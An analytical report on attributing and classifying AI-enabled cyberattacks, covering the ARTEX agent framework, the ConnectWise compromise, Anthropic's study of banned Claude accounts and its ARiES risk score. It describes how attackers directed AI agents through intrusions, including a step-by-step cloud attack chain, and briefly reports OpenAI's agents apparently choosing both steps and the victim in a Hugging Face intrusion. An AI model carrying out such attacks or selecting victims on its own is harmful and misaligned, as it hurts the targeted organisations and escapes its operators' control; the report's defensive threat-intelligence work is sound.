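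A made-up example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 against group A being behind an intrusion. Analysts then find a backdoor that A uses in 60% of its intrusions and other attackers use in 1% of theirs. This multiplies the odds for A by 60, to 3 to 1 in favour. If they instead find ARTEX, which A also uses in 60% of its intrusions but others use in 30%, the odds for A only double, to 10 to 1 against.

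Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the ARTEX framework: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. They include Chinese and North Korean state groups and at least one group that is after money. Extortion gangs also use such frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. A company that recognises ARTEX in its logs therefore can't tell from that alone whether it faces a spy or a gang that will demand a ransom, and the two call for different responses.

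The tool used and the victim's industry are not always enough to identify an attacker. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that on 4 November, India's computer emergency team warned that a group called Crafty Falcon was using ARTEX and other AI tools against financial and cryptocurrency organisations. An attacker whom CrowdStrike did not link to any named group had used ARTEX against South Korean banks from late September. Arete, an incident response company, attributes the Korean attacks to Storm-3358. That may be right, but the tool and the industry fit Crafty Falcon just as well, so the attribution needs other evidence.

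Agents also make custom tools less useful for identifying attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that agents wrote many of their hacking tools during the attacks in the two Latin American campaigns that Trend Micro judged to be separate. A tool used in only one intrusion can't link it to another. Two groups' agents will probably also make similar choices if they use the same framework and model, and a group that switches models might look like two groups.

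### How Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' IT. Its Cloud Backup product had access to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants (each organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud). In October 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials for ConnectWise applications to sign in to these tenants. Nobody has established how the attacker got the credentials. Microsoft counted sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 tenants. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Huntress, a security company, had found sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants by 17 October, with more than 300 successes. The FBI's notice wrongly describes the attempts Microsoft counted as "access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants".

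Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (21 October 2026) attributed the compromise to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. ARTEX alone could not support that conclusion, but Microsoft had other evidence.

The most useful information concerned infrastructure. Between 10 and 14 October, machines that Microsoft associates with Storm-0940 tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. They made more than 151,000 attempts, and all failed. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* explains that indicators from the investigation linked this activity to the later sign-ins with stolen ConnectWise credentials. The agents also kept using the same range of IP addresses as they moved into customers' tenants. This is good evidence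 that one operator was behind both the password attempts and the sign-ins. The evidence that this operator was Storm-0940 is only as strong as Microsoft's link between the machines and the group.

The methods matched too. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, mainly stealing data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it typically gets in by guessing passwords or exploiting internet-facing systems, then keeps its access by adding credentials to existing OAuth applications. Investigators found such credential changes in customers' tenants. This match was stronger evidence in October than it is now, because the FBI's list of ARTEX techniques, published on 13 November, includes adding credentials to OAuth applications. The FBI may have taken that entry from this campaign. Even so, an analyst who finds the same behaviour next year will have to consider any ARTEX user who has learned it.

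Other parties add little independent support for Microsoft's attribution. ConnectWise agreed that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared to be responsible, but it relied partly on Microsoft's intelligence, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise*.

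The case also shows how attributions can become wrong when copied. Microsoft says Storm-0940 has no known aliases, but Infosecurity Magazine gives two, CovertNetwork-1658 and ORB07. In 2024, Microsoft had described CovertNetwork-1658 as a network of hijacked routers that collected passwords, which Storm-0940 and other Chinese groups then used. In STIX, the network should be recorded as an infrastructure object. If a producer lists it as an alias of Storm-0940 instead, recipients will blame the group for other attackers' work.

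### What still identifies people

Attackers who run the same software still need servers, have different goals and make mistakes. The Korean bank attacks are the best example so far. CrowdStrike linked all of them to one IP address, which hosted ARTEX and a publicly readable directory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. A file there contained Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code and the address of a second server, in Hong Kong. That server also had open directories, which contained ARTEX settings and the attacker's Claude Code session histories.

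These histories are a new kind of evidence, because an operator has to tell an agent what they want. The attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, which is better evidence of motive than a list of techniques. In another session, the attacker asked for help with a CV and supplied personal details. CrowdStrike found the Telegram username from that session in other suspicious activity, including a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. It thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but warns that they don't definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

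Analysts can also group attackers by infrastructure when the framework doesn't distinguish them. Censys found that about 650 of 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which may point to a few operators or to one supplier. Infrawatch, another security company, counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. A variant that only one group uses would identify that group about as well as a custom backdoor once did.

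Careful operators can avoid most of this by closing their directories, deleting session histories and renting new servers, or by leaving prompts in someone else's language to mislead investigators. Targets may also reveal less about who is attacking. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable victims, whereas cheap agents can examine everyone closely. A group with narrow interests may then appear to have targets as varied as a criminal gang's. Targets are still useful evidence when few attackers would want them. Greig (2026) notes reports that someone used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies, a choice of victims that suggests espionage far more strongly than the tool does.

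Producers should therefore record the grounds for an attribution along with its conclusion. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese, citing the Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool. OASIS's conversion table would make that a confidence of 50 out of 100. A recipient who has only that number cannot tell when new evidence should change it. By late November, Microsoft had reported that North Korean groups also used ARTEX, which made the tool weaker evidence of a Chinese speaker but did not weaken the evidence from the prompts.

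## What technique lists leave out about orchestration and autonomy

A list of the techniques used in an attack doesn't record how the attacker linked them or whether a person or a model chose each one. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic expect these to become the main differences between the most dangerous AI-enabled attackers and the rest, and they want ATT&CK to cover them.

### Automation, orchestration and autonomy

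Automation means that software carries out steps a person would otherwise do by hand. The criminals behind GreyKettle could write a script that scans a network and tries a hundred common passwords on every machine that accepts remote logins. The script adapts in a limited way, since it skips machines that don't respond, but its author decided in advance what it would do in each case.

Orchestration means choosing, ordering and linking the steps of an attack. Any intrusion with several steps needs it. A person can do it by reading the scan results and picking the next machine to try. Someone who writes a script does it before the attack starts, and an AI agent can do it while the attack is under way.

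Autonomy is the extent to which a system makes the decisions in an attack without a person. One way to tell it from plain automation is to ask whether someone could have listed all the system's possible steps before it started. A script that tries passwords on login pages moves on when it reaches an unfamiliar page. An agent might read that page's code, look for a flaw and write an exploit for it, even though nobody had planned for that page.

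The degree of autonomy can change within a single attack. In November 2026, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that used a framework called CyberStrikeAI. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the attackers broke in by hand through a database server, spent about a day on reconnaissance and then went quiet for two weeks. They then installed a program that carries out commands from a language model on their own server. Within two minutes, the program had examined the machine and set itself up to keep running after a restart. It mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, moving to other machines, stealing passwords and exporting a database took less than an hour.

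The table compares this campaign with others.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who chose the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A password-guessing script | Its user | Its author, in advance |
| GTG-1002 | The operators | Mostly Claude, but operators approved the main escalations |
| Vapor Panda, using ARTEX | The operator | Agents, with instructions from the operator at decision points |
| CyberStrikeAI campaign | The operators | People during the break-in, then a model |

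An ATT&CK technique table has no room for either of the last two columns.

### What Anthropic counted

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned many accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards found some and the company's investigators found others. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of these accounts, choosing ones with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version.

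This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. The average was about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these two figures are so close, an observation probably means that one account used one technique at least once. If so, an account that asked for malware once counts the same as one that asked every day for a month.

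| What the accounts used Claude for | ATT&CK entry | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | T1587.001 | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | T1027 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Disabling or getting around security tools | T1562 | about 55% |
| Injecting code into legitimate processes | T1055 | 30.3% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | 6.5% |

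Five hundred and sixty accounts used Claude to write malware, and 54 used it for lateral movement. Fewer than 12 used it for remote services such as SSH, a common way of logging in to other machines. Most of these attackers therefore used Claude to prepare their tools rather than to work inside a victim's network.

However, the figures cover only what attackers asked Claude to do. Someone who had Claude write malware and then moved through the network by hand appears in the first row of the table but not the last, so the 54 accounts are a poor estimate of how many attackers moved through a network.

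The study also compares the two halves of the year. Account Discovery (T1087), finding out what accounts exist in a system, rose by 8.9%, and Automated Exfiltration (T1020) rose by 6.2%. Develop Capabilities, the parent technique of malware writing, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and the difference is large for a rare technique. If 10% of accounts had used Account Discovery in the first half, the second-half figure would be about 11% if the change is relative and 19% if it is in percentage points.

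Guru and colleagues take the shift as a sign that attackers are using AI more often after they have broken in. The change is in that direction, but the evidence is fairly weak. The median stayed at 16 techniques, the most common techniques hardly changed, and they themselves call the shift subtle. Anthropic may also have become better at spotting this activity during the year, which would raise the activity's share of the bans even if attackers behaved the same.

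### The argument for new categories

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and got the highest possible score on Anthropic's risk scale. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that something other than the number or type of techniques made GTG-1002 dangerous, and point to the way the group had an agent link its techniques together.

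Their argument has three steps:

1. ATT&CK lists the individual steps of attacks.
2. What sets the most dangerous AI-enabled attackers apart is how they link the steps.
3. ATT&CK therefore needs new categories that cut across techniques and describe agentic behaviour.

ATT&CK lists only steps, as people outside Anthropic have also noted. In a press release from Tidal Cyber (2026), Richard Struse, who led the creation of STIX and TAXII, contrasted "the taxonomy" that ATT&CK provides with an "execution layer" that describes the exact steps attackers take to succeed. Struse co-founded Tidal Cyber, which sells such a layer, so he has a commercial interest in this distinction.

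Counting techniques seems to be a bad way to find dangerous attackers. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) gives an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled attackers in the study and about 20 for the most skilled. There is less evidence that linking techniques is what makes attackers dangerous, though the FBI offers some outside support. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), it says that ARTEX greatly reduces the time attackers need to chain techniques together.

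But defenders can learn a lot from which techniques an account uses. Remote services, credential dumping (copying stored passwords from a system), web shells and two other techniques were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts. ATT&CK already has IDs for all five. By looking for them, a defender would probably find many of the accounts that worry Anthropic without knowing anything about orchestration.

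Guru and colleagues reply that this won't last. In the second half of the year, they saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers use models for live operations, and they expect such techniques to become ordinary, leaving orchestration as the remaining difference. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and their evidence for how orchestration sets an attacker apart comes mainly from one group.

Even if both claims are right, the information could go into a STIX field or a separate record of how the steps connect, instead of into ATT&CK.

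### Objections to the evidence

The study covers only attackers who use Claude, because Anthropic can't see those who use other companies' models or run models on their own computers. ARTEX's operators mostly use Chinese models. The study also ended in March 2026, four months before ARTEX appeared on GitHub. Its finding that few attackers used AI for lateral movement is therefore weak evidence about late 2026, when ready-made frameworks were performing it. Verizon published some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

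Choosing accounts with plenty of detail also affects the results. Somebody who asked Claude for only one phishing email would probably not have given Anthropic enough to map. The selected accounts are likely to be the busier ones, so the typical banned account may well have used fewer than 16 techniques. The selection may also help explain why 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, since a coding agent leaves a long trail of commands.

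Guru and colleagues also report that all 13,873 observations matched categories in ATT&CK. This is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, and also weak evidence, even when set beside GTG-1002, that it misses what matters. The researchers extracted only tactics, techniques and procedures from their summaries, so anything else never became an observation. To count orchestrated attacks, they would have needed to ask a separate question, such as how many steps in a row the model took without a new instruction.

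### Whether autonomy can be a technique

Guru and colleagues name several behaviours that have no ATT&CK ID: orchestrating an entire attack, deciding in real time where to go next, carrying out steps under an AI's direction without human intervention, and choosing targets autonomously. They have not published definitions for the new categories, but they say Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could change.

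ATT&CK groups techniques by the goal they serve, such as Discovery for network scanning. Orchestration serves every goal in an intrusion, so to add it as a technique, MITRE would have to list it under all of them or pick one arbitrarily. Even then, an analyst who saw orchestration listed in a record would not learn which steps the agent had linked.

Autonomy seems more like a property of a campaign than of a technique, but a single label for a whole campaign is still too coarse. In the CyberStrikeAI campaign, people carried out the break-in and a model then directed most of the work inside the network. Labeling the whole campaign autonomous would mislead a defender about how the attackers got in, and labeling it human-run would mislead them about how fast the attackers would move afterwards.

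ATT&CK already has entries for groups, software and campaigns as well as techniques, though, and MITRE could add another kind of entry or a field that analysts fill in for each technique a campaign used. Some of the behaviours might also work as ordinary techniques. For example, some ARTEX users had an agent search GitHub for exposed secrets and attack whoever published them. This is partly a way of finding victims, which would fit under Reconnaissance.

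A field for each technique seems the better choice for orchestration. It would let the analyst record that people broke in and a model did the rest. The permitted answers could include "unknown", which victims would often have to choose.

### Whether newer versions close the gap

MITRE has published two main versions of ATT&CK since the study, making some of the study's counts harder to use. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in the study, with 84.4% of the accounts using at least one of its techniques. MITRE has since split that tactic in two because it had come to include behaviours with no common aim, as Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains. Anyone repeating the study today would have to regroup the old counts before comparing them with the new ones.

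The categories that Guru and colleagues asked for still seem to be missing. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts 15 tactics in version 20.0, one more than the study used, but only because MITRE split Defense Evasion. The additions about AI, such as prompt injection, describe single steps. Data theft by AI agents comes closest to what Anthropic wants because it identifies an agent as carrying out the step, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that decided to take the data from one that a person told to take it. Public summaries of version 20 mention no category for orchestration, and MITRE normally uses point releases such as 20.1 for corrections.

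### How Attack Flow records the order of steps

ATT&CK never recorded how human attackers linked their steps, either. In 2022, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published Attack Flow, a STIX extension for describing the order of steps in an attack and the points where it branches. It adds five types of object:

- a flow, which names the attack and points to its first step
- an action, which is one use of a technique, usually with its ATT&CK ID
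- an asset, which is something an action affects, such as a server
- a condition, which says what has to be true for the attack to continue and can lead to different steps depending on the answer
- an operator, which joins several paths with AND or OR

In GTG-1002's attack on one victim's cloud, for example, Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it send requests to internal systems through that server. It then collected SSH keys from internal machines and access tokens from the cloud's metadata service, which supplies running programs with credentials. It used these to move to other parts of the cloud, where it gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records. Guru and colleagues name the techniques for the SSH logins and the compression. The other IDs below are likely matches, and the OR is an assumption, since they don't say whether one kind of credential would have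 been enough.

```
Exploit a public web server (T1190)
  -> CONDITION: the server passes commands into the internal network
       -> Copy SSH keys (T1552.004)
       -> Copy access tokens (T1552.005)
            -> OR: either kind of credential works elsewhere
                 -> Log in to other machines (T1021.004)
                      -> Compress the records (T1560)
                           -> Download them
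```

A defender can learn more from this than from a list of the same IDs. For example, blocking the web server's access to the metadata service would have stopped the token theft, but if the OR is right, the attackers could have continued with the SSH keys. A company with a similar cloud would have to fix both weaknesses.

In STIX, the login step could look like this. The IDs are invented, and the example omits the block that refers to the Attack Flow extension and the fields left out of earlier examples.

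```json
{
  "type": "attack-action",
  "id": "attack-action--c3f10b7e-52a9-4d86-9e14-70b8d2f5a361",
  "name": "Log in to other machines",
  "tactic_id": "TA0008",
  "technique_id": "T1021.004",
  "description": "Claude used credentials that it had collected.",
  "effect_refs": ["attack-action--48d9e6a2-1c7b-4f35-a860-e5931bd07f2c"]
}
```

The "effect_refs" field points to the next step, which here is the compression, but no field records who decided to take that step. GTG-1002's operators gave their approvals between steps, so each approval would sit on an arrow in the drawing.

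A producer could add the approvals to the flow as conditions, such as "an operator approves the use of the credentials". Human readers would understand this, but software would treat it like any other condition, such as a server having a certain flaw. A cleaner option would be to add a field to each action that records whether an operator, a model or a fixed script chose it, but that would need a further extension.

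Attack Flow records speed slightly better because an action can have a start and an end time. A recipient can work out the pace if the producer knows both, but Anthropic published no times for these steps. Even with exact times, a flow describes one sequence and doesn't record that the same agents were working on 30 other targets at the same time.

The order of steps in one attack may also predict an agent's next attack less well than a human team's. People tend to repeat what worked before, whereas Vapor Panda's agents switched to another route when one failed. A flow from the first victim might therefore describe a path the agents never take again.

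Producers can make flows of agent attacks more useful by including the steps that failed. @IT reports that in some of the ARTEX intrusions Google described, the agents lacked the permissions for an action in the cloud, and in others security software stopped them from moving to another machine. Another company could use these details to decide which defences to check first.

### How autonomous real attacks are

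New categories for autonomy would matter most if attackers already let AI systems run whole attacks. Google's statements about whether this is happening changed considerably over the autumn of 2026. Help Net Security reported that in September, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

The same report described the intrusion in which agents worked from the victim's own cloud account, scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing their own errors without help. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Google apparently didn't count it as fully autonomous, perhaps because a person had set it up with a prompt and a file of instructions. CyberInsider reports a narrower version of the claim, that Google had not seen a system that finds and exploits zero-days (flaws with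 no patch yet) from start to finish.

In early November, iTnews reported that GTIG's Rohit Nambiar, discussing Vapor Panda's campaign, saw no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered support this for that campaign. According to The Vanguard USA, the operator told the agents to write web shells and to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also supplied authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The agents used them to forge an administrator's credential and read people's mail, which they could not have done without the operator's file.

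In its next report, published on 16 November, GTIG said attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). GTIG's evidence was exploit_agent, the framework that turns newly released patches into attacks. Google titled a summary *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* and ended it by promoting its own AI security products.

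These statements conflict less than they seem to. exploit_agent looks for flaws that a patch has already fixed, which is easier for a model than finding unknown ones. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that an attacker can then concentrate on a limited set of material, such as the old and new code and the release notes. The automation Google described also covers only the route into a system, and a full intrusion involves much more. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge only in the following three to six months.

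It is also unclear how often exploit_agent succeeded. GTIG found it on an exposed staging server along with data stolen from victims, but public accounts don't specify how many of the break-ins the framework managed without help. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, carefully described it in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* as "set up to" go from a published fix to an attempted break-in. Many AI-written exploits don't work. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did nothing appeared online. GTIG's Kelli Vanderlee expects attackers to make up for a lower success rate by attacking more targets.

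Part of the disagreement arises because "autonomous" can mean either that a system runs without a person or that it chooses its own steps. exploit_agent needs no person while it runs, but Google describes it as always going through the same stages. ARTEX's agents choose among many possible routes, but Vapor Panda's operator kept giving them instructions. A record that called both attacks autonomous would hide this difference. Recording the decisions people made in one field and whether the system could choose its own steps in another would preserve it.

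Google's statements also concern only threat actors, so they don't cover the July intrusion into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents apparently chose both the steps and the victim.

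## How attackers who use AI are scored

A defender who hears about fifty attackers in a week can't investigate them all and needs a way to rank them. Shared records contain a few ratings that can help, but their designers had human attackers in mind. In June 2026, Anthropic published the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is specifically for attackers who use AI.

### The ratings in a STIX record

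A STIX record of the criminals behind GreyKettle, the invented malware, could contain three ratings:

```json
{
  "type": "threat-actor",
  "id": "threat-actor--e19b6c40-7d25-4f83-a6be-1c0d94f27a58",
  "name": "GreyKettle operators",
  "sophistication": "intermediate",
  "resource_level": "team",
  "confidence": 50
}
```

For "sophistication", the skill that an attack requires, OASIS suggests seven values.

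| Value | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| none | Run tools without understanding them, but not attack a chosen target |
| minimal | Use well-known scripts, but not write tools or research targets |
| intermediate | Use existing attack frameworks proficiently and plan the attack |
| advanced | Write their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities |
| expert | Attack unknown vulnerabilities and write tools from scratch |
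| innovator | Work in well-funded teams that discover vulnerabilities and invent new kinds of attack |
| strategic | Plant vulnerabilities in commercial products or their supply chains, as some states do |

These definitions assume that attackers can do only what they, or the people they rely on, know how to do. An attacker at the "minimal" level can't research a target, so a recipient could reasonably put them near the bottom of the list. But an AI agent can now do the research and write the tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen API keys and several financially motivated criminals, who each kept up a campaign against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and concludes that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation.

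An analyst who records such an attacker as "minimal" follows OASIS's definition, but recipients might then ignore someone who has broken into dozens of companies. Rating the person and the agent together as "advanced" would warn recipients, but it would also suggest that the attacker could carry on if the model provider closed the account. It's better to rate the person alone and describe the agent elsewhere in the record, so that recipients can see what the attacker depends on.

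The "resource_level" field has six suggested values: individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. They come from a library of attacker types that Intel published in 2007. OASIS says that a given resource level implies access to at least a certain level of sophistication, but it doesn't specify which levels go together. It also says that a highly skilled attacker may have few resources, while an unskilled one may have the resources of a crime ring.

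The resource level indicates how dangerous an attacker is only if attackers need people and money to reach many victims. In one case that Anthropic describes, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. "Team" might be the correct resource level for that affiliate, but a recipient couldn't tell from it how fast the affiliate worked or how many victims it reached.

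OASIS left both lists unchanged in its 2025 corrections. The lists are open, so a producer could add a value such as "ai-assisted", but other companies' software would have no way to rank it on the scale from "none" to "strategic".

The "confidence" field records how sure the producer is that the record is correct, not how dangerous the attacker is. A producer could enter 95 for a well-documented teenager who has never broken into a network and 30 for a suspected spy. Software that sorted attackers by this field would then rank the teenager first.

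OASIS provides tables for converting verbal scales into this number, and repeated conversion can make a claim sound more certain without any new evidence. "Likely" becomes 70, which falls in the range for "high" on the scale of none, low, medium and high. If a second company reads "high" and enters it in its own record, the number becomes 85, which a third company's software could display as "highly likely".

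STIX has no standard field for risk. An example in the standard shows a fictional company adding a risk score of 10, alongside a "high" impact and a "low" probability. A producer who adds such a score in an extension also has to publish its scale, because recipients can't otherwise tell whether the 10 is out of 10 or out of 100.

### Counting techniques

Analysts also judge attackers by how many ATT&CK techniques they use, which is easy to count in any record that lists technique IDs. They reason that each technique takes time to learn, so a group that uses many is probably experienced and well funded. Guru and colleagues remark that 16 techniques, the median for the accounts they studied, might have been a sign of a mature operation five years ago.

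This reasoning fails when software supplies the techniques. An agent connected to dozens of security tools can use many techniques in an afternoon, whoever is running it.

The count also depends on who is counting. Suppose GreyKettle's criminals use a chatbot to prepare the attack and then carry it out by hand. The victim could list phishing, network scanning and the exploitation of a remote service. The chatbot's provider could list opening the account, asking about targets, writing the email and writing the script. An analyst with both sets of evidence would count seven techniques.

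In the study by Guru and colleagues, the number of techniques an account used correlated with its ARiES score at r = 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two rise exactly in step. Squaring 0.27 gives about 0.07, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the scores. This shows that the two measures are only weakly related, but it is evidence against judging danger by the number of techniques only if ARiES is itself a good measure of danger.

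### How ARiES works

Anthropic scores an account by adding up points for three components, to a maximum of 100.

| Component | Points | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
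| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of actual or potential consequences |

"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution, rather than the usual weakness in the victim's systems. Direct programmatic access and Claude Code get the most points for the interface because they can automate actions. Claude grades the attacker's skill from the account's prompts and use of tools, considering, for example, whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf. The total places the account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical.

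Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. According to Guru and colleagues, multiplication suits the question of whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one ingredient fails. They wanted to know which attackers and techniques deserve the most attention, so they chose addition, which keeps a score meaningful when one component is absent or unclear. For example, a novice experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread by itself, or somebody who clearly intends harm might use Claude to write working malware that Anthropic has no evidence anyone has used yet.

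The table below applies both formulas to four accounts, using invented component values. The multiplied score is 100 times the product of the three components, each divided by its maximum.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice whose agent writes a working worm | 0 | 32 | 20 | 52 | 0 |
| Criminal with finished but unused ransomware | 28 | 30 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
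| Skilled intruder whom Claude barely helped | 33 | 3 | 10 | 46 | 3 |
| Criminal using Claude Code inside a victim's network | 28 | 30 | 24 | 82 | 55 |

For the novice, addition gives 0 + 32 + 20 = 52, while multiplication gives 0 × 0.91 × 0.67 = 0. An investigator working from the multiplied scores would probably never look at the account, even though it contains a working worm.

Because the score is a sum, the skilled intruder's account gets 46 points, close to the average of 46.8 in Anthropic's study, even though Claude gave this person almost no help. An account could even reach 65 with no points for the model's contribution, which is odd for a score meant to measure how much AI enables an attacker.

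The two examples that Guru and colleagues give against multiplication are also weaker than they seem. Under ARiES's definitions, neither account would necessarily score zero on any component. The threat component includes skill and evasion as well as intent, and the impact component includes potential consequences, which working malware clearly has. Multiplication would lower these scores, but probably not to zero. Addition is still a reasonable way to decide whom to investigate first, since missing a worm could do far more harm than taking up some of an investigator's time with a false alarm.

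The weights are only partly public. Guru and colleagues give the maximum for each component but not how the points are divided within it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 35 threat points depend on skill. They also don't give the score at which each tier begins.

### Does the score produce its own results?

Anthropic scored the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues had mapped to ATT&CK. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker.

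The scoring method may explain part of that gap. Someone who moves between machines is already inside a network, so investigators will tend to give the account more points for impact. The study also reports that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest "per-actor risk weight" in Anthropic's scoring. If accounts get extra points for using these techniques, the gap partly reflects the weights the researchers chose. But the phrase could also mean only that accounts using them had high scores on average, and the published description doesn't make clear which meaning is intended.

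A fairer test would compare lateral movement with something outside the score, such as whether a victim confirmed a break-in. Guru and colleagues don't report such a test.

To avoid circularity when they examined technical skill, they removed it from the total and compared it with the remaining components. The correlation was only 0.28. Removing skill also left the ranking of the accounts almost unchanged, with the top six in the same order. They conclude that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of how much help the attacker gets from AI.

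The true correlation could be stronger than 0.28, because the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic banned, and unskilled people who achieved nothing alarming were less likely to be banned. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. Claude's grades are also estimates based on prompts, and random errors in them would lower the correlation further. The remaining components cover intent, evasion and impact as well as the model's help, so they don't measure only what AI contributed.

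The results for interfaces suggest that the scoring rules don't determine all the findings. Accounts get more points for using Claude Code or the API than for using the chat interface, yet Guru and colleagues found no statistical difference between the risk profiles of the three groups. The interface may be worth few points, or the chat users Anthropic banned may mostly have been those whose behaviour was more alarming in other ways.

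GTG-1002's score of 100 is weak evidence for the study's claim that orchestration sets the most dangerous attackers apart. None of the published components measures orchestration directly. The closest is the interface, but 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. Anthropic's investigators had also studied the campaign closely before the company published the score, and their judgement is part of the impact component. The scale also stops at 100, so a group that used the same methods against 200 organisations and got into all of them couldn't score any higher.

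### Why more accounts reached medium risk

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but say better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could bring more intrusions into the sample and also raise the scores. If investigators collected more evidence about each account, the same behaviour could score higher on intent or impact.

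More capable models could also raise scores. Anthropic released several during the year, and the vulnerability component depends partly on what the model can do. The same request from the same person could therefore have scored higher in early 2026 than in spring 2025. This would reflect a real increase in risk, but not a change in attackers' behaviour.

Reporting the share of scores above a cut-off can also make a modest change look large. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), an increase of about 7 points in the average would move the share from 33% to 56%.

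Anthropic could test some of these explanations by rescoring the accounts from early in the study with its current classifiers and the same amount of evidence per account. The study doesn't mention such a test, so the rise is decent evidence that the accounts Anthropic catches have become more worrying, but weaker evidence that attackers in general have.

### Who can calculate the score

A victim can't calculate an ARiES score, because it has neither the attacker's prompts nor Anthropic's classifiers. At most, it can judge the damage to its own network and perhaps match the attacker's servers with those of a known group.

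Another model provider could build a similar score from its own logs, but 60 points from one company wouldn't mean the same as 60 from another, because they would use different classifiers and different models to grade skill. The attacker in the Mexican breach used both Claude and GPT-4.1, so Anthropic and OpenAI would each have scored only part of the attack.

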